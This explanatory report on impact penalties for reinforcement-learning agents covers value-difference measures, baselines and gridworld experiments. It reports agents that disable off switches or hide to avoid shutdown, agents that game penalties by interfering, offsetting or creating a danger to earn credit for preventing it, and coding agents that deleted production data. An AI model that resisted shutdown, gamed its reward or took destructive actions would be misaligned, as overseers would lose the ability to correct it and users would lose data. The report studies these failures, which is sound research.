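# Specifying Value Functions for Side Effects: Reward Misspecification in Impact Measures

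## What is a side effect, and why does the reward function miss it?

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from an artificial agent's reward when the agent disturbs its environment, to discourage damage without requiring the designer to list every kind in advance. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford, Berkeley and elsewhere have worked on such measures since about 2015, mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The most developed kind bases the penalty on how much a disturbance changes a set of *value functions*, each of which scores how well the agent could still do at some goal. Somebody has to choose those functions, and if they omit something people care about, the penalty omits it too, which repeats the mistake the penalty was supposed to correct.

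### A robot, a box and a vase

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. This example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), and most later papers on the subject use some version of it.

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the full condition of the room at one moment, including the positions of the robot and the box and whether the vase is standing or broken. At each time step the robot (the *agent*) takes an *action*, such as a step forward, and the room enters a new state. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 ten steps away is worth about 17 now.

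The *value function* puts these together. It gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows the best policy from there on:

V_R(s) = max over π of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here π stands for a policy and E for the average over chance events. The subscript R is needed because the same room has different values under different reward functions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a reward for putting flowers in the vase. Under that reward, a room with an intact vase has a high value and a room full of shards has no value, even if the robot's present job doesn't involve flowers.

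Suppose the designer gives the robot 50 points when the box arrives and subtracts 1 for every step it walks. The straight route takes six steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes eight. Ignoring discounting, the straight route scores 44 and the detour 42, so the robot breaks the vase to gain two points. It would do the same for a hundredth of a point, because leaving the vase out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero, and any gain on the task outweighs zero. Amodei and colleagues concluded more generally that such an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

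If the designer had thought of the vase, the reward function might have subtracted 10 points for breaking it. The straight route would then have earned 34 points and the detour 42, reversing their order. The *true reward* is the reward function that would express everything the designer wants, and nobody can write it down in full. *Reward misspecification* is any difference between the true reward and the reward function the agent receives.

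### Unnecessary effects and harmful ones

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent does not need in order to achieve its objective. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room causes a side effect, because it can cross without breaking anything. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the contrasting example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the task requires it. A side effect is therefore a change to the environment that the task does not require and the reward function does not cover.

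Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, instead defined a negative side effect as a reduction in the value still attainable under the true reward. If a robot flattens an empty carton on its way across the room, that is a side effect under Krakovna's definition because the task didn't require it. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, it isn't a negative side effect if nobody wanted the carton, because no value is lost. Applying their definition therefore requires knowing what people want, which is the information missing from the reward function. Much of the trouble with impact measures comes from trying to prevent harm in this sense with little more than the information needed to apply Krakovna's definition.

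The same gap appears when a user gives a language model an instruction instead of a hand-written reward function. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a directory of five files. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old configuration file that held the only copy of the production credentials. Real cases have been more damaging. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, and in 2026 an agent running in the coding tool Cursor erased PocketOS's production database and its backup. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, draws on both definitions. It counts a non-trivial outcome as unintended harm if the user did not ask for it, a careful agent could have finished the job without it, and it breaks a normal expectation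 of context or safety.

Not every accident is a side effect in this sense. A cleaning robot that is still learning to mop might try putting the wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues classed this as a problem of *safe exploration*, because the harm happens while the agent is learning how the world works and can occur even if the reward function is perfect. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use "side effect" more broadly, for undesirable effects that the agent's model of the world leaves out. This report follows the narrower usage of Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Their test supposes an oracle that finds the best policy for any reward function it is given, so any harm that remains is due to the reward function.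 If the reward function penalised electrocution, the oracle's policy would never put the mop in the socket, but with the designer's reward of 50 and −1, it would still go straight through the vase.

Better learning therefore does not help, and results from small experiments are consistent with this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small grid-based test worlds. In several of them, the agent sees one reward function but is scored on a second, hidden one. In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and loses 1 per time step, and a box blocks the way. The hidden score also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. Across these worlds, two strong learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, became quite good at collecting the visible reward but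 did badly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for dealing with a goal it could not see, but the result illustrates that competence at the stated task does not prevent side effects.

### The half of the reward that nobody writes

Lindner and colleagues divide the true reward into two components:

R_true(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

The *task reward* R_task covers what the agent should accomplish, and the *environmental reward* R_env covers how it should treat its surroundings, whatever the task. In the example, the 50 points for the box and the penalty for each step belong to the task reward. The 10 points for the vase belong to the environmental reward, as do penalties for scratching the furniture, shorting out a socket, bumping into a person, and other side effects, in a list with no obvious end.

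Designers usually get the task reward roughly right, because the task is the reason they built the agent. The environmental reward has to cover everything else that could happen. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, add that people forget preferences about the environment because the world already satisfies them. For example, in a house where people live, the vases are already standing and the sockets already work, so nobody thinks to ask for either.

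The usual fix is to watch the agent misbehave and add a term to the reward function for each new kind of damage. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) object that this is tedious and does nothing about effects the designer neither foresaw nor observed. The list of terms also grows with the agent's abilities. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider an AI meant to cure a person's cancer. Killing the patient and destroying every cell in the body would satisfy that goal, so the designer adds a clause against killing. A more powerful system needs further clauses against imprisoning people, then against reducing their happiness or sense of liberty. A robot that can only push boxes needs a short environmental reward, R_env, because what R_env must cover depends on which states the agent can bring about. A designer may not know those states in advance.

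A similar difficulty arose earlier in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were looking for rules from which a program could work out the results of actions, and they met a difficulty they named the *frame problem*. McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) define it as the problem of how to avoid stating all the "fluents" that an action does not change. A fluent is any property that can vary from one situation to the next, such as the colour or position of a block. The rule that painting a block makes it red does not imply anything about where the block is afterwards, so someone has to add that painting does not move it. With 20 actions and 100 fluents, they could have to write close to 2,000 such statements.

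Logicians found workable answers. Raymond Reiter's, which *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* adopts, gives each fluent a single axiom listing every way an action can make it true or false. The program then assumes that nothing else changes the fluent. This works if the list is complete, which is an empirical question.

The problem is harder for reward functions because they have to cover what an action *ought* to leave unchanged, which depends on what people want. A reward function also has the wrong default, since it gives no weight to any property the designer did not list, whereas Reiter's scheme assumes that a property stays as it is unless a listed cause changes it. An impact penalty can be understood as an attempt to reverse this default, giving the agent a reason to leave alone whatever the designer forgot.

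### Charging the agent for its impact

In the notation of Lindner and colleagues, slightly shortened, the agent's reward becomes:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

R_spec is the reward function the designer wrote, containing whatever parts of R_task and R_env the designer thought to include. The *baseline* b_t is a state used for comparison, usually the state at time t if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state s_t is from the baseline. The *penalty weight* λ ≥ 0 sets how much that distance counts against the specified reward.

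Suppose that d adds up to 1 over the whole trip if the vase breaks and to 0 if it survives. The straight route now earns 44 − λ and the detour still earns 42, so any λ above 2 sends the robot around the vase. If there were no detour, the robot's only alternative would be to stand still and earn 0, so it would break the vase to deliver the box as long as λ was below 44. With λ between 2 and 44, the robot therefore avoids the damage it can avoid but accepts the damage that the task requires. R_spec contains no term for vases, but d has to register a broken vase and treat it as a bigger change than, say, the dent the robot's wheels leave in the carpet.

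Amodei and colleagues proposed this kind of penalty in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer", which would either penalize the agent for changing the environment or limit its total impact. They thought a general penalty could work partly because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also argued that side effects are probably bad on average, since they disrupt a state that people have already arranged to suit themselves. For the same reason, Lindner and colleagues regard a penalty on change as a coarse approximation of R_env. Amodei and colleagues also warned that the result may depend heavily on how the designer describes the state, since a spinning fan could be represented as a constant feature of the room or as an endless series of changes.

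Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper dated 2015 that appeared in 2017, used the same subtraction, U = u − μR, where u is the AI's goal, R is the penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. They compared the world where the AI is turned on with the world where it stays off. In one version, the designer describes the world with millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the penalty grows as turning on the AI shifts their probabilities. Another version replaces the variables with a large set of utility functions, which score whole outcomes much as a reward function scores states. The penalty is then the largest difference that turning on the AI is expected to make to any of them. They wrote that the set would ideally cover more or less everything humans may care about, and suggested that an AI might have to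 choose it.

That second version is close to the measures that later researchers built from value functions, and it has the same weakness. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that people want an AI to have low *negative* impact, and that nobody can define the negative impacts in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the subtraction, with a weight that adjusts during operation instead of a fixed λ. What goes into d has been harder to settle. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna thought it probably impossible to build a useful impact measure that ignores human values.

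Value functions let the designer put those values in. If d is a weighted sum of changes in several value functions, the designer can include one that drops when a vase breaks and another that drops when a factory releases something toxic, and can give the second far more weight. Lindner and colleagues accepted in 2021 that this lets a penalty distinguish harmful effects from harmless or welcome ones. But they objected that the functions would have to approximate R_env well enough "on the complete state space", that is, in every state the environment can be in, including those the designer has never pictured. Writing such functions is, in their words, "again prone to reward misspecification". A designer who forgot the vase when writing R_spec can forget it again when choosing the value functions, and the robot will then break it despite the penalty. They concluded that how to specify this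 notion of value was "still an open problem".

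## How does a value-difference penalty work?

Value-difference measures compute d, the distance from the baseline, by comparing what the agent could still achieve in the actual state with what it could have achieved in the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) wrote their general form as:

d(s_t, b_t) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(b_t) − Vₓ(s_t) )

Here x ranges over the goals the designer has chosen to track, and Vₓ is the value function for goal x. The weight wₓ sets how much that goal counts. The *summary function* f turns each change in value into a contribution to the penalty.

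### One calculation, step by step

Suppose the robot has just broken the vase, and the designer tracks two goals: putting flowers in the vase and making a mosaic from the shards. The baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had stood still, with the vase intact. Starting from the baseline, the best policy for the flower goal would earn 10, and the best policy for the mosaic goal would earn 6 because the robot would first have to break the vase. In the actual room, the flower goal is worth 0 and the mosaic goal is worth 8. Subtracting the actual values from the baseline values gives 10 for the flowers, a loss, and −2 for the mosaic, a gain.

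The next step applies f to each difference. If only losses count, f(δ) = max(δ, 0), and the differences become 10 and 0. With a weight of ½ on each goal, d is 5. If all changes count, f(δ) = |δ|, the differences become 10 and 2, and d is 6. If gains can offset losses, f(δ) = δ, the gain on the mosaic cancels part of the loss on the flowers, and d is 4. The choice of f matters most for how the penalty treats welcome changes and for whether an agent resists being shut down.

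With λ = 1 and only losses counted, a single penalty of 5 lowers the straight route's score from 44 to 39. The detour still scores 42 if it changes neither value, so the robot takes it. But the robot needs the values 10, 6, 8 and 0 to calculate this, and finding each value function means solving a separate reinforcement learning problem. An agent that tracks thirty goals has to learn how well it could do at each of them, in addition to learning its actual task.

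### Relative reachability and AUP

*Relative reachability* tracks one goal for every state in the environment, namely getting to that state. The value function for state x is its reachability:

reach(s, x) = max over π of E[ γ_rᴺ ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. A state the agent already occupies scores 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. With γ_r = 1, the undiscounted version, distance has no effect, and the score is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching x.

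Discounting matters when damage is reversible. If the robot can glue the vase back together, undiscounted reachability registers no loss. Krakovna explained on AXRP that discounted reachability still registers one, because states with an intact vase now take longer to reach than if the robot had walked around it.

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, and counts only losses:

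d_RR(s_t, b_t) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( reach(b_t, x) − reach(s_t, x), 0 )

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which replaces the states with a finite set of *auxiliary reward functions* that nobody asks the agent to pursue. A function might reward keeping the floor clean, or it might assign rewards at random. AUP counts gains in value as well as losses. If the set contains one function per state, giving a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect each reward only once, the values become reachabilities again.

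Turner and colleagues wrote the penalty in terms of *action values*. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward under auxiliary function i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for i. The *no-op*, ∅, is the action of doing nothing.

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

AUP's formula is still a difference in values. When rewards depend only on the state, Qᵢ(s, a) equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The reward in s appears in both Q-values and cancels, leaving γ times the gap between the expected value of the next state if the agent acts and if it waits. The formula therefore already contains a baseline, the state that one step of doing nothing would have produced.

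The size of a Q-value is arbitrary, since doubling every number in a reward function leaves the best policy as it was. Turner and colleagues therefore divided the penalty by a normalising term:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), with SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This version of SCALE requires all auxiliary rewards to be positive. If the agent could collect 200 points across the auxiliary goals after a no-op, and an action reduces that total by 20, the ratio is 0.1. If an action ends the episode, the agent loses all 200 points and the ratio is 1. The designer can instead divide by the penalty of a mild reference action.

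Either way, the division cancels only a factor that all the auxiliary functions share, so each function's scale still acts as a weight, even if the formula has no explicit weights. If a designer multiplies one function by ten and leaves the others alone, changes in its value count ten times as much relative to changes in the others.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later simplified the normalisation in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* by dropping SCALE and taking the average change over the auxiliary functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the comparison with a default action but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores, which can come from a smaller language model.

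### Two vases, eight states

Suppose a room holds two vases, each either intact or permanently broken. The robot stands on the left or the right, can walk freely between the two positions, and can break either vase. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In the baseline, both vases are intact, and from there the robot can reach all eight states.

If the robot breaks the left vase, it can still reach the four states in which that vase is broken. It can no longer reach the other four, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks both vases, it can reach only two states, one for each place it can stand, and the penalty is 6/8 = 0.75. Counting gains as well as losses would not change these numbers, because the robot could already reach all eight states before it broke anything.

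Earlier work on safe exploration often used a simpler measure, the *unreachability* of the baseline, 1 − reach(s_t, b_t). It captures only whether the robot can get back to the room with both vases intact. The measure is 1 whether the robot has broken one vase or both, so it gives a robot that has broken one no reason to spare the other. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability largely to fix this insensitivity to the amount of damage.

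The fix is only partial. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (½)ᵏ. In a room with a hundred vases, the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the tenth adds less than 0.001, and the penalty for breaking all hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

The penalty also doesn't depend on what the vases are. If the left one is a museum piece and the right one is a jam jar, the penalty for breaking either is still 0.5. The weights in the formula can reflect the difference, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. For example, a designer could give a weight of 3/16 to each of the four states where the museum piece is intact and 1/16 to each of the other four. The penalty is then 0.75 for breaking the museum piece and 0.5 for breaking the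 jam jar. But the designer has to know which object is the museum piece and choose the three-to-one ratio.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀, which works if the agent is the only thing that changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small world called Sushi where other things change it too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, and a penalty measured from s₀ penalizes the agent for that loss. The agent can avoid this by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. This is *interference*, where the agent disrupts a process unrelated to its task to avoid a higher penalty.

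Krakovna and colleagues (2020) later formally defined interference. Their definition sets the task reward to zero, so the agent earns only the term meant to prevent side effects. The term creates an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing.

Their smallest example has two states, and by default the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and cannot go back. The agent earns a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, with no baseline. It does better by keeping the world in x₀ unless tasks that require x₁ are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that require x₀. With γ = 0.99, they must be at least 100 times as likely, so the agent would interfere under most assumptions about future tasks.

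The *inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, removes this incentive. The customer eats the sushi even if the agent does nothing, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) proved that, in deterministic environments, their future-task reward with this baseline creates no incentive to interfere. In that setting, the reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

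The inaction baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In the Vase world, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it keeps the room different from the baseline, and the penalty for that difference applies at every later step. The agent's best plan is therefore to take the vase off, collect the 50 points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

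Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent it. At each step, the penalty compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives no further penalty for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it.

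Turner and colleagues connected each baseline to an assumption about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had arranged things well when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way would keep things in order. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging their surroundings in response to the agent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

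### Effects that arrive later

Comparing one step at a time misses delayed damage. If the robot puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step and the penalty is zero. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that moment, so the penalty is zero again.

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. From the actual state and from the baseline state, the agent simulates a future in which it does nothing, and it compares the values along the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) replaced each value in the formula with a rollout value:

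RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [ Vₓ(s) + γVₓ(s′) + γ²Vₓ(s″) + … ]

The states s′ and s″ are those reached from s after one and two steps of doing nothing. Suppose a goal has value 1 while the robot can still save the vase and 0 once the vase has broken, and the vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value of the actual state is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. In the baseline, the vase stays off the belt and the rollout value is 1. The robot is therefore penalized for a loss of 0.81, whereas a direct comparison would find no loss.

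AUP has the same weakness without rollouts, as Turner and colleagues showed with an off switch. Their agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two time steps, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. The best policy for that function would disable the switch at the second step anyway, so disabling it at the first step changes the action value by only 1. If the baseline were being shut down, the change would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 from their experiments. Their planning agents used rollouts to compare values at the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a comparison at one moment still misses anything that happens afterwards, so their version sums over the whole future.

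Rollouts require a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing, and they can mislead. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, so the penalty reflects a landing the agent hasn't prepared for. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Another failure led Krakovna and colleagues to change their recommendation. In their 2020 example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterward doesn't reduce that penalty, and once the agent is outside, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. Under the inaction baseline,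 the vase is still standing, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door. They now recommended the inaction baseline, which measures from the start of the episode and had produced offsetting in the Vase world.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but people want only the first. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the effect's role in the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the consequences, but it rescues the vase to keep it from breaking, so it should not undo the rescue. No existing baseline distinguished between these cases.

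Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose more than it gained by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough for this might also outweigh real side effects. Such a reward would also give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and many tasks have no single finished state to reward.

### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

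In small simulated worlds, the agent can do nothing by choosing the no-op action, but Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is less well defined elsewhere. A car on a winding road, for example, will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an agent driving that car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would also spill in the crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

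Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues wanted it to be a safe policy, and said that designing one for continuous control was an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) wanted it to represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, to filter out events the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for impact, not a standard for judging performance. On that view, a bad outcome in the baseline is not a mistake in itself, but the crash is a reason to doubt that the no-op describes the default for a moving car.

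Chaotic environments are a problem under either view. If small disturbances grow, as they do in weather, almost any action leads to a state far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expected that a penalty would either be strong enough to stop the agent from acting at all or too weak to prevent real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested comparing probabilities, averaged over all the disturbances that the agent doesn't cause, instead of comparing two particular histories. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that did this.

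### The Sushi, Vase and Box experiments

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested the combinations of baseline and measure in three gridworlds. Sushi tested for interference and Vase for offsetting. Box, the side-effects world from AI Safety Gridworlds, tested for insensitivity to magnitude. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it.

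The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes under each combination and averaged the results over 20 training runs with different random seeds. They scored the agent on a hidden performance function, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. "Attainable utility" in the table is AUP's measure without a fixed baseline.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts |
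|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails Box | Fails Box; offsets in Vase if discounted | Fails Box |
| Relative reachability | Interferes in Sushi | Offsets in Vase, except when undiscounted and counting only losses | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility (discounted only) | Interferes in Sushi | Offsets in Vase when counting all changes; mixed results when counting only losses | Passes all three |

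In Box, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, no better than having no penalty. Whichever way it pushes the box, the agent ends up on the far side and cannot restore the starting state, so both paths receive the maximum penalty of 1. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out many more future states than a box the agent can still push.

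The baseline mattered more in the other two worlds. In Vase, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, so the penalty had caused the bad behaviour it was meant to prevent. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses, because the agent could put the vase back. Taking it off the belt therefore incurred no penalty, and the agent had nothing to offset.

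In Sushi, an unpenalised agent scored 0.8, since it could reach the goal equally fast with or without disturbing the dish. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. Unreachability avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent in this test can never restore the starting state, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices.

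These results come from favourable conditions. The agents had a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to, and exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. The result for each combination also uses whichever of eight penalty weights, between 0.1 and 300, scored best on the hidden performance function. A designer who had that function could give it to the agent directly. Each world also contains only one object that can come to harm, so no measure had to weigh harm to a valuable object against harm to a trivial one.

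## Why is the size of a change not enough?

Penalizing the amount of change led the agent to take the right path in the Box world because the bigger change was also the worse one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the opposite is true. An AI system runs the plant and earns reward in proportion to the plant's production rate. It can choose among several reactions, each producing a different mix of waste, some toxic and some as harmless as oxygen. To protect the surroundings, the designer subtracts a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle.

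### Two reactions, one penalty

Suppose reaction A makes product worth 10 points and releases 2 kg of toxic waste, while reaction B also makes 10 points' worth and releases 5 kg of harmless gas. With a penalty weight of λ, they score:

A: 10 − 2λ

B: 10 − 5λ

At λ = 0, the two reactions tie. At any λ above 0, A scores 3λ higher than the other reaction. Above λ = 5, even A scores below zero, so the system does best by stopping the plant. No positive λ makes the system choose the harmless reaction, which yields just as much as A, so the designer gets either toxic waste or no production.

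A penalty can also produce a worse result than no penalty. If B yielded 13 points instead of 10, a system without the penalty would choose it. With the penalty, B would score 13 − 5λ, which is lower than A's score once λ exceeds 1. A designer who raised λ above 1 out of caution would therefore switch the plant from the harmless gas to the toxic waste.

Now suppose the penalty measures harm, at 20 points per kilogram of toxic waste and nothing for the gas, with λ = 1. Reaction A scores 10 − 40 = −30 and B scores 10, so the system runs B. In a value-difference measure, the designer would get this result by tracking a goal such as keeping the river drinkable, whose value falls by 40 under A and does not change under B. When B is available, any penalty on toxic waste above zero is enough to make the system choose it. The size of the penalty matters if A is the only reaction, because the system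 would then run A if the penalty were below 5 points per kilogram and stop the plant if it were above 5.

Replacing mass with a more refined measure of size doesn't solve this. With equal weights, relative reachability doesn't account for toxicity, just as it didn't account for the difference between a museum piece and a jam jar.

### When the change is an improvement

Some side effects are welcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine the system finding a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while it does its other work. People would want it to go ahead, but a penalty on all change would give it a reason not to. They argue that an analysis of impact measures shouldn't neglect very good surprises, even though they may be unlikely.

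The system's behavior depends on the summary function f, which turns a change in value into a penalty. Suppose a value function for the climate stands at 100 in the baseline and 103 if the system captures the carbon. Then f receives 100 − 103 = −3. The absolute form, which counts all changes, turns this into a penalty of 3, the same as for three points of damage. The loss-only form gives 0, so the penalty neither encourages nor discourages capture, and the system would not capture the carbon if doing so reduced its other reward by even a hundredth of a point. The signed form gives −3. Subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward, so the system gains 3λ for capturing the carbon and will do it whenever that reduces its other reward by less than 3λ.

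The published version of AUP by Turner and colleagues uses the absolute form. Lindner and colleagues credit AUP with distinguishing positive impact from negative, but their own summary of the method gives its f as the absolute value, which is inconsistent with that claim. With well-chosen auxiliary functions, AUP can separate harm from changes that nobody cares about. An agent using it would choose reaction B, because the harmless gas doesn't change the value of a clean river. But AUP can't separate harm from benefit. Cleaning a polluted river and polluting a clean one could change the same value function by the same amount, and would then receive the same penalty. Choosing better value functions doesn't help, because the absolute value removes the sign.

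This also affects benefits that the task is meant to produce. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna about an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The patients live longer and do many different things as a result, and a designer could hardly list every good consequence in the reward function. Krakovna agreed that these consequences are difficult to specify and can be hard to separate from side effects. The absolute form penalizes the agent for any of these benefits that changes an auxiliary value.

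### The off switch

Turner and colleagues admitted that penalising gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. They did it because designers who discover a mistake in the reward function need to be able to turn the agent off and fix it. If the agent predicts that it will be shut down unless it acts, it has a motive to avoid shutdown, for instance by hiding in the factory, because it can't earn its main reward once it is off.

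An agent that is off can't pursue its auxiliary goals either, so their values in the baseline are very low, and hiding raises them. A penalty on losses alone therefore does nothing to discourage hiding. A penalty on all changes discourages it strongly. In the example from the previous section, where the one auxiliary function rewards the agent for staying on, remaining active is worth 250 and being shut down is worth 0. Before any weighting or scaling, the three forms of f give these penalties:

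| Summary function | A value falls by 3 | A value rises by 3 | The agent avoids shutdown (0 becomes 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 3 | 3 | 250 |
| Losses only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed | 3 | −3 | −250 |

The signed form, the only one that rewards carbon capture, is also the only one that pays the agent to resist being turned off.

Turner and colleagues tested the first two forms in a gridworld called Correction, which has the same kind of off switch. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave it alone and fail the task. AUP with rollouts did this. A variant of AUP that counted only losses disabled the switch, although it passed the other four test worlds. Relative reachability, which also counted only losses, disabled it too. The comparison between the two versions of AUP is the most informative because they differ only in f.

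Krakovna and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern with their own agents in an off-switch world taken from Turner's work. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under every loss-only version of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under any absolute version. Raising the penalty weight can't prevent this if the penalty for disabling the switch is zero.

Their results with the starting-state baseline are harder to interpret. All of Krakovna's versions left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner's starting-state agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300.

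The absolute form doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues noted that the pattern doesn't hold in another off-switch world, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warned that penalising gains can hinder desirable change more than penalising losses does, as happens with the captured carbon.

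A designer could try to get around this by using different forms for different goals, such as the signed form for the climate and the absolute form for the agent's ability to keep running. This is mathematically possible, but the designer would have to decide for each goal whether gains are welcome.

### Credit for closing a valve

An agent that gets credit for preventing losses can get more of it by creating the danger itself. Suppose a valve keeps water out of a basement where a library stores its books. The goal of keeping the books dry has a value of 10 as long as the agent can still close the valve in time, and 0 once the basement floods. If the valve is left open, the basement floods after five steps. The penalty uses the signed form and the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with one step of doing nothing.

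Without rollouts, the agent gets no penalty for opening the valve, because the books are still dry and it could still save them. It gets no penalty for waiting either, since waiting is the baseline. At the last moment when it can still save the books, doing nothing would take the value from 10 to 0, so closing the valve gives f = 0 − 10 = −10, and the agent receives a reward of 10λ. It can then open the valve again. Each round leaves the basement as dry as before and gives the agent 10λ more than it would have received by never touching the valve.

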